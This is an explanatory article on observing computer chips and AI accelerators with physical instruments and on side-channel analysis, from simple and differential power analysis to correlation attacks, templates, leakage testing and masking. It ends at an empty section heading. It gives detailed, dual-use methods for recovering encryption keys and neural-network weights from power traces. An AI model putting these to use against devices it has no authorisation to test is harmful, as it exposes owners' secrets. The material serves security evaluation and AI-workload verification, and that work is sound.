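# Observing computer hardware with physical instruments: what probes reveal about processors and AI accelerators, and why they do not reach whole clusters

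## What do oscilloscopes, logic analysers and related instruments measure in a computer?

A running computer's chips draw current, put voltages on the wires between them, heat up and give off weak radio waves, all of which instruments can record. Hardware engineers measure these effects to find faults in their own designs, mostly with the oscilloscope, which records how a voltage changes over time, and the logic analyser, which records many digital lines at once as zeros and ones. Security researchers have found that similar recordings can reveal what a machine is computing. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys work in which power measurements exposed encryption keys, the inputs and design of machine-learning models, the behaviour of a device's user and the instructions a processor was running. More recently, in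 AI governance, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether an inspector could use the current flowing into an AI chip to confirm that it does only the work its operator has declared.

### Processors and GPUs

A processor is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, which act as tiny switches. Some circuits built from these switches store bits, the zeros and ones that represent numbers, and others combine bits to do arithmetic. A clock, a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, synchronises the circuits. With a 920 MHz clock, one cycle lasts about 1.1 billionths of a second. During each cycle, signals pass through the arithmetic circuits, and at the end the results go into registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use. When a new number overwrites an old one, some bits flip and others stay the same. How many flip depends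 on the numbers, and much of the research on measuring chips relies on this.

Registers hold very little data. Most of a program's data sits in larger, slower memory, often on separate chips, and travels to and from the processor over wires. Other wires connect processors to each other.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common chip for AI work, is a processor that runs many threads in parallel. Each thread is a sequence of instructions with its own piece of the data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a guide from the largest maker of GPUs, describes a GPU as a collection of "streaming multiprocessors" connected to one shared memory. Each multiprocessor has its own registers, cache (a small, fast memory) and arithmetic units. An ordinary processor, the CPU, starts the work and exchanges data with the GPU over a link such as PCIe, the standard expansion slot, or NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection.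 One launch can start millions of threads, which the hardware runs in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data.

This makes measurement harder, because thirty-two results reach the registers at roughly the same moment and an instrument outside the chip records their combined effect. Other warps also run at the same time. According to lecture notes from IIT Kanpur in India, one multiprocessor in a recent NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 128 arithmetic cores in four clusters, each with its own warp scheduler.

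Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so GPUs also contain tensor cores, which do only this. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one tensor-core instruction on a small NVIDIA chip. The instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 one, and all 32 threads of a warp supply the inputs from their registers and receive the results. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, has 336 billion transistors and 896 tensor cores spread over 224 multiprocessors (NVIDIA, 2026).

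Rubin's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is sealed inside the same package as the processor, delivers up to 22 terabytes a second. NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes a second to other GPUs, and the PCIe link carries about a quarter of a terabyte a second. The PCIe slot is the easiest of these for an engineer to reach, but it carries roughly one ninetieth as much traffic as the HBM.

### Why switching shows on the outside

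Every wire and transistor on a chip has some capacitance, meaning that it takes a little electric charge to raise its voltage. When a bit goes from 0 to 1, that charge comes out of the power supply. When it goes back to 0, the charge drains away to ground. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V uses an energy of CV², all of which ends up as heat by the time the bit has returned to 0. Multiplying by how often this happens gives the standard formula for dynamic power, the power that switching consumes:

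P = αCV²f

Here P is the power in watts, α is the activity factor (the share of the circuit that switches in a given cycle), C is the total capacitance in farads, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency in hertz. The capacitance is fixed when the chip is made. Voltage and frequency change with load, but they do not depend on the individual numbers in a calculation. The activity factor does depend on those numbers, so two runs of the same program at the same voltage and frequency can differ in power because the data made more bits flip in one of them.

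Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. An observer learns much less from this static power, which is the leakage current times the voltage. Sanjaya and colleagues note that it has become comparable to dynamic power in many modern devices. The useful signal is therefore added to a large, mostly uninformative background.

Power is voltage times current, so a chip that consumes 1,000 W at 0.8 V draws 1,250 A. To avoid running that much current through a cable, the supply delivers power to the card at a higher voltage, 12 V on many cards, and regulators mounted next to the chip convert it. At 12 V, the same 1,000 W needs only about 83 A, which an engineer can easily measure. But the current also passes through the regulators and a bank of capacitors that store charge and even out sudden swings in demand, so the current in the cable is a smoothed version of the current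 in the chip.

Currents also have effects at a distance. A current produces a magnetic field around it, and when the current changes, the field changes too and induces a voltage in any nearby loop of wire. Charges that speed up or slow down also emit electromagnetic waves, which is how a radio transmitter works. A chip whose clock drives pulses of current billions of times a second is therefore a weak, unintentional transmitter.

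The near field is the zone close to a radiating source, and the far field is the zone beyond it, where the radiation travels as a wave. Horvath and colleagues place the boundary at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. They measured an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card whose 2,565 MHz clock gives a wavelength of about 12 cm. They put the chip at 2.5 cm across, so the far field should begin about 1 cm away. They add that the chip may not be the part that radiates, which matters because the boundary distance grows with the square of D. If a 25 cm stretch of circuit board did the radiating, the boundary would be about a metre away. Of their two antenna distances, 25 cm would then be in the near field and 100 cm would be close to the boundary.

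### Oscilloscopes

An oscilloscope repeatedly measures the voltage at its input and stores each reading as a number. To record a current or a field, a resistor or a coil must first convert it to a voltage. One recording of a physical signal while the device works is called a trace, and three specifications determine how faithful it is.

An instrument's bandwidth is the range of frequencies it can measure. Manufacturers quote the frequency at which it shows a pure sine wave at 70.7% of its true height. *Evaluating Oscilloscope Bandwidth, Sample Rate, and Key Specifications*, a primer from the instrument maker Tektronix, therefore recommends a bandwidth five times the highest frequency of interest, which keeps the error under 2%.

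Sampling rate is the number of readings per second. The Nyquist theorem requires more than two samples per cycle of the signal's fastest component. Otherwise, fast changes appear in the recording as slow ones, an error called aliasing. In practice, Tektronix advises at least 2.5 samples per cycle, and ten if the software connects the samples with straight lines.

Horvath and colleagues made their close-range recordings at 20 billion samples a second, on a chip they had set to 920 MHz. That gives about 22 samples per clock cycle, enough to trace the signal's shape within each cycle. Recording the RTX 4090's 2,565 MHz clock directly takes more than 5.1 billion samples a second, or about 6.4 billion by Tektronix's advice. At 20 billion, the oscilloscope would still take nearly eight samples per cycle. Bandwidth is the harder requirement to meet, since the five-times rule requires almost 13 GHz,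 and the researchers call the equipment for direct sampling at such frequencies very expensive.

More expensive oscilloscopes solve this particular problem. The top model in Keysight's *Infiniium UXR-Series Oscilloscopes* has a bandwidth of 110 GHz and takes 256 billion samples a second on each of four channels.

The third specification, resolution, is the number of steps the instrument divides its voltage range into. Keysight's machine has 10 bits, or 1,024 steps. If those steps covered a current of 0 to 100 A, each would be about 0.1 A, and data-dependent variations smaller than that would mostly be lost to rounding. Slower converters usually have finer steps. Kimpson used a 16-bit instrument, with 65,536 steps, at about 200,000 samples a second.

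An oscilloscope usually has at most four inputs, while a memory bus has dozens or hundreds of wires. Its recording time is also short. At 20 billion samples a second, a memory of ten million samples fills in half a millisecond, far less time than one step in training a large model. An ordinary digital oscilloscope also captures in bursts, with gaps while it processes the last one. Tektronix puts the rate at 10 to 5,000 captures a second, so an event that happens only once can easily occur during a gap and be missed.

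### Logic analysers

Logic analysers appeared at about the same time as the first commercial microprocessors, because engineers debugging those chips needed more inputs than an oscilloscope had. Tektronix's *What is a Logic Analyzer?* gives a typical range of 34 to 136 channels. The instrument can handle this many because it discards almost everything about each signal. It stores a 1 when the voltage on a line is above a threshold and a 0 when it is below, so it does not record the height of the signal, the slope of its edges or any noise.

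In timing mode, a logic analyser samples on its own internal clock, which shows when lines change relative to one another. In state mode, it samples on a signal from the target, so it records the values that the circuit itself was using. Both modes depend on a trigger, the rule that decides which stretch of data to keep. An oscilloscope typically triggers on a simple event, such as a voltage crossing a level. A logic analyser can trigger on a particular binary pattern across a whole bus, or on the hundredth occurrence of an event. Because it records continuously and discards the oldest data, it can also keep what came just before the trigger.

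Logic analysers have trouble with the speed of modern AI hardware. A current Keysight module has 136 channels and follows up to 4 billion bits a second on each in state mode. By IIT Kanpur's figures, the memory attached to the Blackwell chip has 512 data wires carrying 28 billion bits a second each, which is almost four times the module's channel count and seven times its speed per channel. Those wires also use three voltage levels, which a single threshold cannot tell apart. The module stores 400 million samples, which would last a tenth of a second at its top state rate.

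Attaching probes can disturb the machine. Each probe adds capacitance to the line it touches, which slows the signal's edges. Tektronix warns that in a fast system, too much capacitance can stop the circuit from working.

### Current sensors

The simplest way to measure a current is to put a shunt, a resistor with a very low, exactly known resistance, in the current's path and measure the voltage across it. By Ohm's law, 50 A through a thousandth of an ohm gives 50 thousandths of a volt. The method is robust and captures steady current as well as changes, but installing the resistor requires breaking into the supply line. Hall-effect sensors avoid direct contact with the current by measuring its magnetic field. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source power meter that uses these sensors and takes 20,000 readings a second.

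They also explain why one sensor per GPU is not enough. A PCIe card can draw up to 75 W through its slot, on two supply voltages, and up to 600 W more through one or two separate cables. The voltage sags under load, so each path needs a voltage reading as well as a current reading. Their modules have a worst-case error of around 4 or 5 W on a 12 V supply, which is accurate enough to compare the energy use of two programs but far too coarse to detect a few flipped bits.

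A Rogowski coil wraps around a cable without cutting it and works on the same principle as the loop of wire described above. *Magnetic Compression of Compact Tori Experiment and Simulation* (2026), an account of a plasma-physics machine, explains the principle for the much larger pulses used in such work. The current in the cable produces a proportional magnetic field, the coil's voltage follows the field's rate of change, and adding up the voltage over time recovers the current. A perfectly steady current induces no voltage.

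Kimpson put such a coil on one of the supply lines of an H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The probe responds to changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so the recordings omit the steady level of the current. He did not record voltage, so they show current but not power. He took about 200,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 100 kHz, and no filter removed the faster changes that the probe let through, so these appeared in the recordings as false lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. While the chip was training a model, aliasing added at most 0.32% to the variance of the signal. When the chip was idle, the aliased content could be up to 13 times as strong as the genuine signal.

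### Near-field probes and antennas

A near-field probe is a small pickup held just above the chip and connected to an oscilloscope. The chip's electromagnetic field weakens quickly with distance, so the probe responds mainly to the circuits beneath it. Unlike a supply-current sensor, it can therefore record activity from a single multiprocessor while leaving out most of the chip. It also bypasses the smoothing capacitors, so it picks up changes within a clock cycle.

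Close-range probing requires access to the chip. Horvath and colleagues' close-range experiment used a small chip with exposed silicon. On a large card, a heatsink covers the chip, and they point out that removing the heatsink from a consumer GPU can easily destroy the card. A probe in one position also records little of the activity elsewhere on the chip, which matters for AI programs that spread their work over every multiprocessor.

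An antenna needs no such access. Horvath and colleagues used one on the RTX 4090 with a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its tuning and filtering in software. They treated the clock's radiation much as an AM radio treats a broadcast, as a wave s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft + φ), where f is the clock frequency, φ is a fixed offset and A(t) is a strength that rises and falls with the chip's activity. The radio shifts the signal down in frequency so that only A(t) remains. A(t) changes slowly enough that they could record it at 4 million samples a second, instead of the 5.1 billion they would otherwise have needed.

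The receiver picked up almost nothing outside a slice of the spectrum 2 MHz wide, so the quickest change it could show took about half a millionth of a second, or some 1,300 clock cycles. Choosing the slice is also risky. In the tests, the card's memory radiated much more strongly than its processor clock, but the researchers tuned to the clock because they expected it to carry finer detail about the data. Under a heavier load the clock jumped to 2,865 MHz, well outside the slice, although a somewhat weaker signal remained at 2,565 MHz.

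### Direct probing, side channels and telemetry

These instruments support two quite different kinds of observation, and the chip's own sensors offer another.

Direct probing means reading the signals that a computer sends on purpose. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* did this to the memory bus of servers to break hardware protections for confidential data, using an interposer (a small board placed between two components to record the signals passing between them). Direct probing yields the actual bits without statistical analysis, although encryption may leave them unreadable. It reaches only signals that cross an accessible wire. Reading anything that stays inside the silicon requires microscopes and beams aimed at the chip, or a side channel.

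A side channel is an unintended physical effect of computing, such as power draw or radiation, that carries information about the computation. Current sensors, near-field probes and antennas all measure side channels. Their recordings contain only a faint effect of the data, mixed with the effects of everything else the chip was doing. Recovering a data value requires a leakage model, which predicts the size of the signal from the data, and a statistical method such as correlation power analysis, which finds the guess at a secret value that best predicts the measurements.

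Telemetry is the data a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and clock speed. It also starts as a physical measurement. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA cards apart and found shunt resistors on most models from 2012 onwards. But the manufacturer processes the readings in undocumented ways before users see them. On the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre GPUs, the paper found that the reported power reflects only 25% of the running time. Repeated readings of the same 325-millisecond program on an A100 ranged from 80 W to 200 W. The paper also measured an error of about 5%, or 35 W on a 700 W chip, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives 5 W.

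NVIDIA's software now also offers a running total of energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because the ordinary power reading is averaged over one second, which blurs short operations together. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads the same counter ten times a second and the sensors for the rest of the server once a second, which is frequent enough to calculate electricity costs.

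External meters can also miss changes that a card's own sensor records. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory at Heidelberg University, compared an AMD card's own power reading with a meter on its supply lines. The card's reading was about 20 W too low, and over a whole training run the energy totals differed by 11.7% for one model and 15.9% for another. But the card's reading showed rapid changes in the workload, while the external one looked smooth. The laboratory attributes this to the regulators and capacitors on the board, though a meter taking a few hundred readings a second would have missed the fastest swings anyway.

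Set against the 2,565 MHz clock of the RTX 4090, the recording rates in all this work span ten orders of magnitude:

| Instrument | Readings per second | At a 2,565 MHz clock |
|---|---|---|
| Keysight's fastest oscilloscope | 256 billion | 100 readings per cycle |
| Oscilloscope used by Horvath and colleagues | 20 billion | 8 readings per cycle |
| Software radio used by Horvath and colleagues | 4 million | one reading every 640 cycles |
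| Current recorder used by Kimpson | 199,808 | one every 12,800 cycles |
| Power meter built by van der Vlugt and colleagues | 20,000 | one every 128,000 cycles |
| NVIDIA's power telemetry | about 10 | one every 256 million cycles |

Telemetry can also be falsified, and a faster sensor would not prevent this. An engineer tuning her own machine has no reason to doubt the readings, but an inspector checking someone else's machine gets them through software run by the other party, who could alter them. Kimpson's experiment assumes that the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU but cannot touch the probe, which the inspector owns.

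## How does a recorded signal become evidence about a computation?

A trace is a list of numbers without labels. To interpret it, an analyst predicts what it should look like under each of several hypotheses about the computation, then checks which prediction fits best. Sometimes the best fit is visible by eye, but more often finding it takes statistics over thousands of traces. Researchers developed most of these methods to extract encryption keys from smart cards, the small chips in bank cards and SIM cards. The same reasoning works for any fixed value that a chip uses repeatedly, such as a weight in a neural network.

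### Reading one trace by eye

The simplest method is to record one trace and look at it. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999), the paper that started public research on power measurements, calls this simple power analysis. Its example is a smart card running DES, an old encryption standard that repeats one scrambling step 16 times. The trace clearly shows all 16 repetitions. At a finer scale, the clock cycles differ, mainly because different instructions draw different amounts of current.

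A power trace can reveal a secret when the secret determines which instructions run. The encryption scheme RSA raises a number to a secret exponent, and a common program for this goes through the exponent's bits from left to right, squaring the running result for every bit and also multiplying when the bit is 1. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) shows a trace in which the multiplications draw more power than the squarings. A low bump followed by a taller one is a 1, and a low bump alone is a 0, so an analyst can read the key directly from the trace.

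Comparing two traces can reveal more than examining one. The 2011 paper compares two runs of a phone-authentication command with the same key and different inputs. The traces match at first, then diverge, and match again only after the analyst shifts one of them by 21 clock cycles. The program evidently took different branches in the two runs, one lasting 20 cycles and the other 41.

Programmers can prevent most of this by writing code that follows the same sequence of instructions whatever the secret is. The data still affects the signal, but this effect is much smaller and usually disappears in the noise of a single trace.

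### Comparing averages

Averaging many traces brings out that small effect. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's method for doing this is called differential power analysis, and the 2011 paper demonstrates it on a smart card running AES-128, the standard successor to DES. The AES-128 key has 16 bytes. The chip first combines each key byte with an input byte by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. It then replaces the result with an entry from a fixed, public table called an S-box. Each looked-up value therefore depends on one known byte and one secret byte, which has only 256 possible values.

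Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 encryptions with the same key and different random inputs. At the first table lookup, the readings averaged 120 on the oscilloscope's scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10.7. The researchers knew the key, so they could sort the traces by the last bit of the looked-up value. The readings averaged 116.9 when that bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. This gap of 5 is only about half the standard deviation, so a single reading is a very poor guide to the bit. But the average of 2,000 readings is uncertain by only about 0.24, so a gap of 5 between two such averages is unmistakable.

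An analyst who does not know the key tries all 256 values of the byte. For each guess, she calculates the bit the chip would have produced for each input, sorts the traces into two groups by that bit, and subtracts one group's average from the other's at every moment in the recording. A wrong guess sorts the traces roughly at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√m for m traces. The right guess sorts them by a bit the chip actually computed, so spikes remain at the moments when the chip handled that bit. On this card the right byte was 103. Its difference trace had large spikes, while the difference traces for the neighbouring guesses were nearly flat.

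The same 4,000 traces serve for all 16 bytes, so the analyst runs 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests, whereas trying every complete key would take 2¹²⁸. The analyst also does not need to know beforehand when the chip handles the bit, because the spikes appear at that moment. In the 1999 experiments, one bit changed a card's current by about 40 millionths of an ampere, several times smaller than the normal variation at that point, but the effect was clear after 10,000 traces. Kocher and colleagues had by then extracted keys from almost 50 products.

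The predictions from wrong guesses are not completely random, however. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) gives an example from DES in which a wrong guess predicts the chosen bit correctly for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. That agreement alone would give a false spike, called a ghost peak, about three quarters as tall as the true one. Sometimes a ghost peak is taller than the true one, because the chip handles several bits together and the test ignores all but one of them. More traces do not fix this, and in the paper's experiment the ranking of the guesses had already settled with 200.

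### Correlating with a leakage model

Correlation power analysis (CPA), which Brier and colleagues proposed as a remedy, uses all the predicted bits together. It needs a leakage model, and two of these dominate the literature:

- The Hamming weight of a number is the count of 1s in its binary form. Six is 0110 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2.
- The Hamming distance between two numbers is the count of bits that change when one replaces the other. Going from 0011 to 0110 changes two bits, so the distance is 2.

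Hamming distance follows directly from the physics of switching and suits a register in which a new result overwrites an old one. Hamming weight is the special case in which the old value is zero, which happens on chips that clear a set of shared wires before sending each new value. Brier and colleagues write the model as

W = a·H(D ⊕ R) + b

where W is the measured power, D is the new value, R is the value it replaces, ⊕ is XOR and H counts the 1s. The constant a is the power per flipped bit, and b covers everything else in the chip and the instrument, noise included.

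The analyst does not need to know a or the average of b. She only needs to know whether the readings rise and fall with the predictions, which Pearson's correlation coefficient measures. For predictions hᵢ and readings wᵢ with averages h̄ and w̄,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the readings, plotted against the predictions, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

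In a simple invented example, a chip multiplies each input by a secret number, either 3 or 5. The analyst knows the inputs and has one power reading for each.

| Known input | Product if the secret is 3 | Hamming weight | Product if the secret is 5 | Hamming weight | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 00011 | 2 | 5 = 00101 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 = 00110 | 2 | 10 = 01010 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 = 01001 | 2 | 15 = 01111 | 4 | 2.2 |
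| 5 | 15 = 01111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 | 3.8 |

The readings average 2.5, so they deviate from their average by −0.4, −0.6, −0.3 and 1.3. The predictions for a secret of 3 also average 2.5, and they deviate by −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 2.6. The sums of squares are 3.0 for the predictions and 2.3 for the readings, so the correlation is r = 2.6/√(3.0 × 2.3) ≈ 0.99. For a secret of 5, the same steps give r = 0.7/√(2.75 × 2.3) ≈ 0.28, so the readings fit a secret of 3 better.

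It favours 6 as strongly as 3. Multiplying the inputs by 6 gives 6, 12, 18 and 30, whose Hamming weights are also 2, 2, 2 and 4. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left and adds a zero at the end, so the number of 1s stays the same. Under this model, 3, 6, 12 and 24 therefore give identical predictions for every input, and no number of traces can distinguish them.

A different model may separate the two secrets. If the analyst knows that the register held 1 before each product arrived, she can predict Hamming distances of 1, 3, 1 and 3 for a secret of 3, and 3, 3, 3 and 5 for a secret of 6. In encryption, the S-box also helps separate candidates, because it scrambles its input so irregularly that two keys rarely lead to the same predictions. Neural networks consist largely of plain multiplications and additions, so such ties matter more to anyone trying to recover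 their weights.

Brier and colleagues needed only 40 traces from an unprotected 8-bit chip running DES. Predictions based on the correct guesses for the eight parts of the key had correlations of 87% to 92% with the traces, against 67% to 77% for the best wrong guesses. On a 32-bit processor, they took 100 traces, and the correct guesses had correlations of 47% to 82%, still higher than the wrong guesses for the same part of the key. For that test, they already knew exactly how the software stored its tables.

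If a prediction covers only l of the m bits that switch together, its correlation with the recorded signal is multiplied by √(l/m), so predicting 4 bits of 32 leaves about 35% of the full value. The loss is greater on parallel chips, where more bits switch at once, so Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted switching of all 32 threads in a GPU warp, whereas earlier work had modelled a single thread.

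Real chips also depart from both models. A switch from 0 to 1 may draw more or less power than a switch from 1 to 0, and some bits drive longer wires than others. Kocher and colleagues found in 2011 that Hamming models are a reasonable approximation for software on some 8-bit chips but work less well on larger processors. If a CPA test finds nothing, the chip may leak very little, or the analyst may have the wrong model.

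Some researchers have used the same tests to work out secret algorithms rather than keys. They try many candidate calculations and keep those that correlate with the measured power. Each confirmed calculation then supplies known inputs for guesses about the next step.

### How noise sets the number of traces

In the model above, the correlation for the right guess depends on the ratio of the data-dependent part of the signal to the noise. The Hamming weight of a random byte has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 bits. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the effect of 14 flipped bits, the correlation is about 0.1, and if the noise is ten times larger, it is about 0.01.

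The textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, *Power Analysis Attacks* (2007), uses the standard theory of correlation coefficients to turn such a figure into a number of traces. A correlation calculated from N traces differs a little from the true one by chance. Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), converts it into a quantity whose random error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(N−3), whatever the true correlation is. The analyst needs the right guess, with true correlation ρ, to beat a wrong guess whose true correlation is zero. Both estimates have errors, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2/(N−3)). Requiring the gap to be Z standard deviations wide gives

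N ≈ 3 + 8(Z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²

With Z = 3.719, a given wrong guess scores higher than the right one only once in 10,000 attempts. A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 2,750 traces, and 0.01 requires about 277,000. For small correlations the formula is close to N = 28/ρ², so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many traces. Even a correlation of 0.99 requires about seven traces, so the four readings in the example above could easily have pointed to the wrong secret by chance.

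Collection time depends heavily on how the device works. Kocher and colleagues captured 65,536 AES encryptions on a programmable chip in one recording lasting a few seconds, and had the complete key 125 seconds after starting. Recording the same number one at a time on that chip took over an hour. At that rate, 277,000 traces would take more than four hours.

The formula gives a rough estimate and can be well off in a particular case. It compares the right guess with one wrong guess at one known moment, but a real search tests many guesses at many moments. *Power Analysis Part V*, a Georgia Tech lecture (Mooney, 2025), works through an example with 256 guesses and 1,000 moments in the trace, which gives 256,000 correlations and many more opportunities for a high score by chance.

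The assumption that wrong guesses have no correlation is also false, as the ghost peaks showed. In *Success through confidence*, Thillard, Prouff and Roche (2013) compared two formulas for CPA's success rate with thousands of simulated attacks on AES. They found that the formula that included the correlations of wrong guesses matched the results well, while the one that ignored them was less accurate. They accept the simpler approach for judging general trends but not for predicting a precise success rate.

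Thillard and colleagues also studied the problem that a real analyst cannot check her guesses against the true key. In one of their runs, the top-ranked guess was right after 280 measurements and wrong after 420. They tested a rule of accepting a guess only if it had also ranked first earlier in the data. Accepted guesses were right more often, by up to 15%, but the rule rejected some correct answers, so fewer attacks succeeded overall. That trade is often worthwhile, because an analyst can find a missing piece of a key by trying all its values, while a wrong piece that she believes to be right makes the whole result wrong.

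A laboratory that certifies chips wants to know how much a recording shortens the search for a secret, even when the right guess does not come first. *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks* (Béguinot and Rioul, 2025) gives quick-to-compute formulas that bound this reduction from the amount of information the recording carries about the secret.

### Templates from an identical device

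An analyst who owns another device of the same type can replace CPA's general rule about bits with measurements. She runs her device with values she chooses, records many traces for each value, and stores a statistical description of each set of traces, called a template. A template typically contains the average reading at several moments and how those readings vary together. She then compares a trace from the target with every template and picks the value under which that trace is most likely.

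The AES measurements on the smart card can serve as two very simple templates. If the bit is 1, readings follow a bell curve centred on 116.9, and if it is 0, one centred on 121.9. A new reading of 110 is about 1.6 times as likely under the first curve as under the second. That is weak evidence, but the likelihood ratios of independent readings multiply, so ten readings like this one would give odds of about 110 to 1. Real templates combine many moments of the trace, so one recording can give much stronger evidence. The 1999 paper reports that a version of this approach found DES keys with fewer than 15 traces from most smart cards.

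Building templates requires a matching device and control over the values that it processes, and even then, two chips of the same model never have exactly the same electrical behaviour. The stochastic approach needs less preparation and falls between a template and a Hamming model. As Sanjaya and colleagues describe it, the analyst assumes that the signal is a weighted sum of the individual bits and fits the weights to measurements made with a single known key. Each bit can then have its own effect without a separate template for every value.

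A matching device can also help an analyst who then uses ordinary correlation. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) first ran networks with known weights on a second, identical GPU module to find out when and where the chip handled each weight.

### Testing for leakage without recovering a secret

To find those places, they used a test that involves no guessing at all. Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) asks only whether the signal depends on the data. In its usual form, an evaluator records one set of traces with the same input every time and another set with random inputs, while the key stays the same. In the *BarraCUDA* version, one set had a fixed weight and the other had random weights. At each moment, the evaluator compares the two sets with Welch's t-test:

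t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is the average reading in a set, s is its standard deviation and n is its number of traces. The denominator is the uncertainty in the difference between the averages, so t is the difference divided by its uncertainty. Evaluators usually treat a value beyond ±4.5 as leakage, because chance alone produces one only about once in 150,000 comparisons. The two groups of AES readings described earlier would give a t of about 15 if each had 2,000 traces. In a recording with a million points, about seven would exceed the threshold by chance, so evaluators repeat the test on fresh traces and keep only the points that exceed it both times.

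A positive result means that something in the signal varies with the data, but it does not identify what varies, and the cause may be harmless. For example, the chip might be loading an input that the attacker already knows. To recover a secret, the analyst needs an intermediate value that depends on only a few unknown bits, a model of how that value affects the signal, and enough traces to distinguish the right guess from the closest wrong ones. Horvath and colleagues chose TVLA for locating weights because it usually requires far fewer traces than correlation, but they note that the leakage it finds may not be exploitable.

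A negative result is weak evidence too. Random bytes have an average Hamming weight of 4, so if the evaluator's fixed input puts a byte with exactly four 1s in a register, the two averages agree at that moment even though the register leaks. The test also compares only averages, so it misses signals that differ in other ways, and one of the main defences against power analysis produces such signals.

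### Masking, shuffling and higher-order analysis

The defence is masking. Before handling a sensitive value X, the chip draws a random number R and calculates A = X ⊕ R. It then works only on A and R, which engineers call shares, and draws a new R for each run. Each share is random on its own, so an observer who learns only one learns nothing about X. The programmer has to adapt every step of the calculation to work on shares. For the S-box step, the chip may have to build a new scrambled table whenever the masks change.

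When a single bit X is split into two shares, the shares are equal if X is 0 and different if X is 1. Each share is 1 half the time in both cases, so sorting traces by X and comparing averages shows no difference. If the chip handles both shares at the same moment, however, the number of 1s is 0 or 2 when X is 0, and always 1 when X is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the spread is different. An analyst can detect this difference by subtracting the average from every reading and squaring the result before running the usual test.

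If the chip handles the shares at different moments, she multiplies the two deviations from average. With shares of 0 or 1 and an average of ½, the product is +¼ when X is 0 and −¼ when X is 1, so its sign reveals X. This is second-order analysis, and methods that combine two or more parts of the signal are called higher-order.

Because the readings are noisy, combining them takes many more traces. For one-bit shares with independent noise, the correlation between X and the product of the two readings equals the product of each reading's correlation with its own share. If each of those correlations is 0.1, the combined correlation is 0.01, and the analyst needs about 277,000 traces instead of the 2,750 that would be enough without the mask. With three shares, the correlation falls to 0.001 and the analyst needs about 28 million. The analyst must also find the points in the trace that correspond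 to the shares. Even with two shares, a trace of 1,000 points contains almost 500,000 pairs to consider. Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, report that sophisticated attacks on protected devices commonly require many millions of traces.

The effectiveness of masking therefore depends on noise. If each reading had a correlation of 0.9 with its share, a two-share mask would raise the number of traces needed only from about 16 to about 25.

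Evaluators have adapted their tools to masked chips. *How to Estimate the Success Rate of Higher-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (2014) addresses devices on which the attack is impractical for an evaluator but might still be worthwhile for a determined attacker. Its method measures how the device leaks and uses this to calculate how likely an attack is to succeed with a given number of traces. Schneider (2022) extended the t-test to higher orders, so that it can detect differences in spread as well as in average.

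Schneider also developed algorithms that calculate higher-order correlations in one pass through the data, which saves a lot of storage when there are millions of traces.

Higher-order analysis is also useful on neural networks that have no mask to defeat. One weight multiplies many different inputs during a single run, and Horvath and colleagues combined the signals from several of those multiplications to reduce the number of recordings they needed.

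Shuffling protects a chip by hiding when it processes each byte. AES treats its 16 bytes independently at the table lookup, so the chip can process them in a new random order each time. An analyst who looks at one fixed moment then sees the byte she wants in only one trace out of 16, so her correlation falls by a factor of 16 and she needs 256 times as many traces. If she instead adds up the readings from all 16 moments, the sum always contains the right byte, and its noise is only √16 = 4 times as large as one moment's. She then needs about 16 times as many traces as she would without shuffling, or 44,000 instead of 2,750.

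GPUs have a milder, unintended version of this problem because the exact cycle in which a warp runs varies between recordings. Horvath and colleagues dealt with it similarly, by averaging each trace over three to five clock cycles.

In *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011) tested masking, shuffling and added noise on a programmable chip and found that these countermeasures increased the number of traces an attack required. Brier and colleagues think that no single countermeasure is absolutely secure, but that combining two or more is very effective in practice.

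Designers can also limit how many traces an analyst can collect. In an example from Kocher and colleagues, a device destroys its 256-bit key after ten uses. To keep at least 192 bits unknown, the designer can let the device leak at most 64 bits in total, or 6.4 bits per use. Other designs replace the key at regular intervals with a scrambled version of itself, so that partial knowledge of the old key does not help with the new one.

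## What can be read from the wires between chips?

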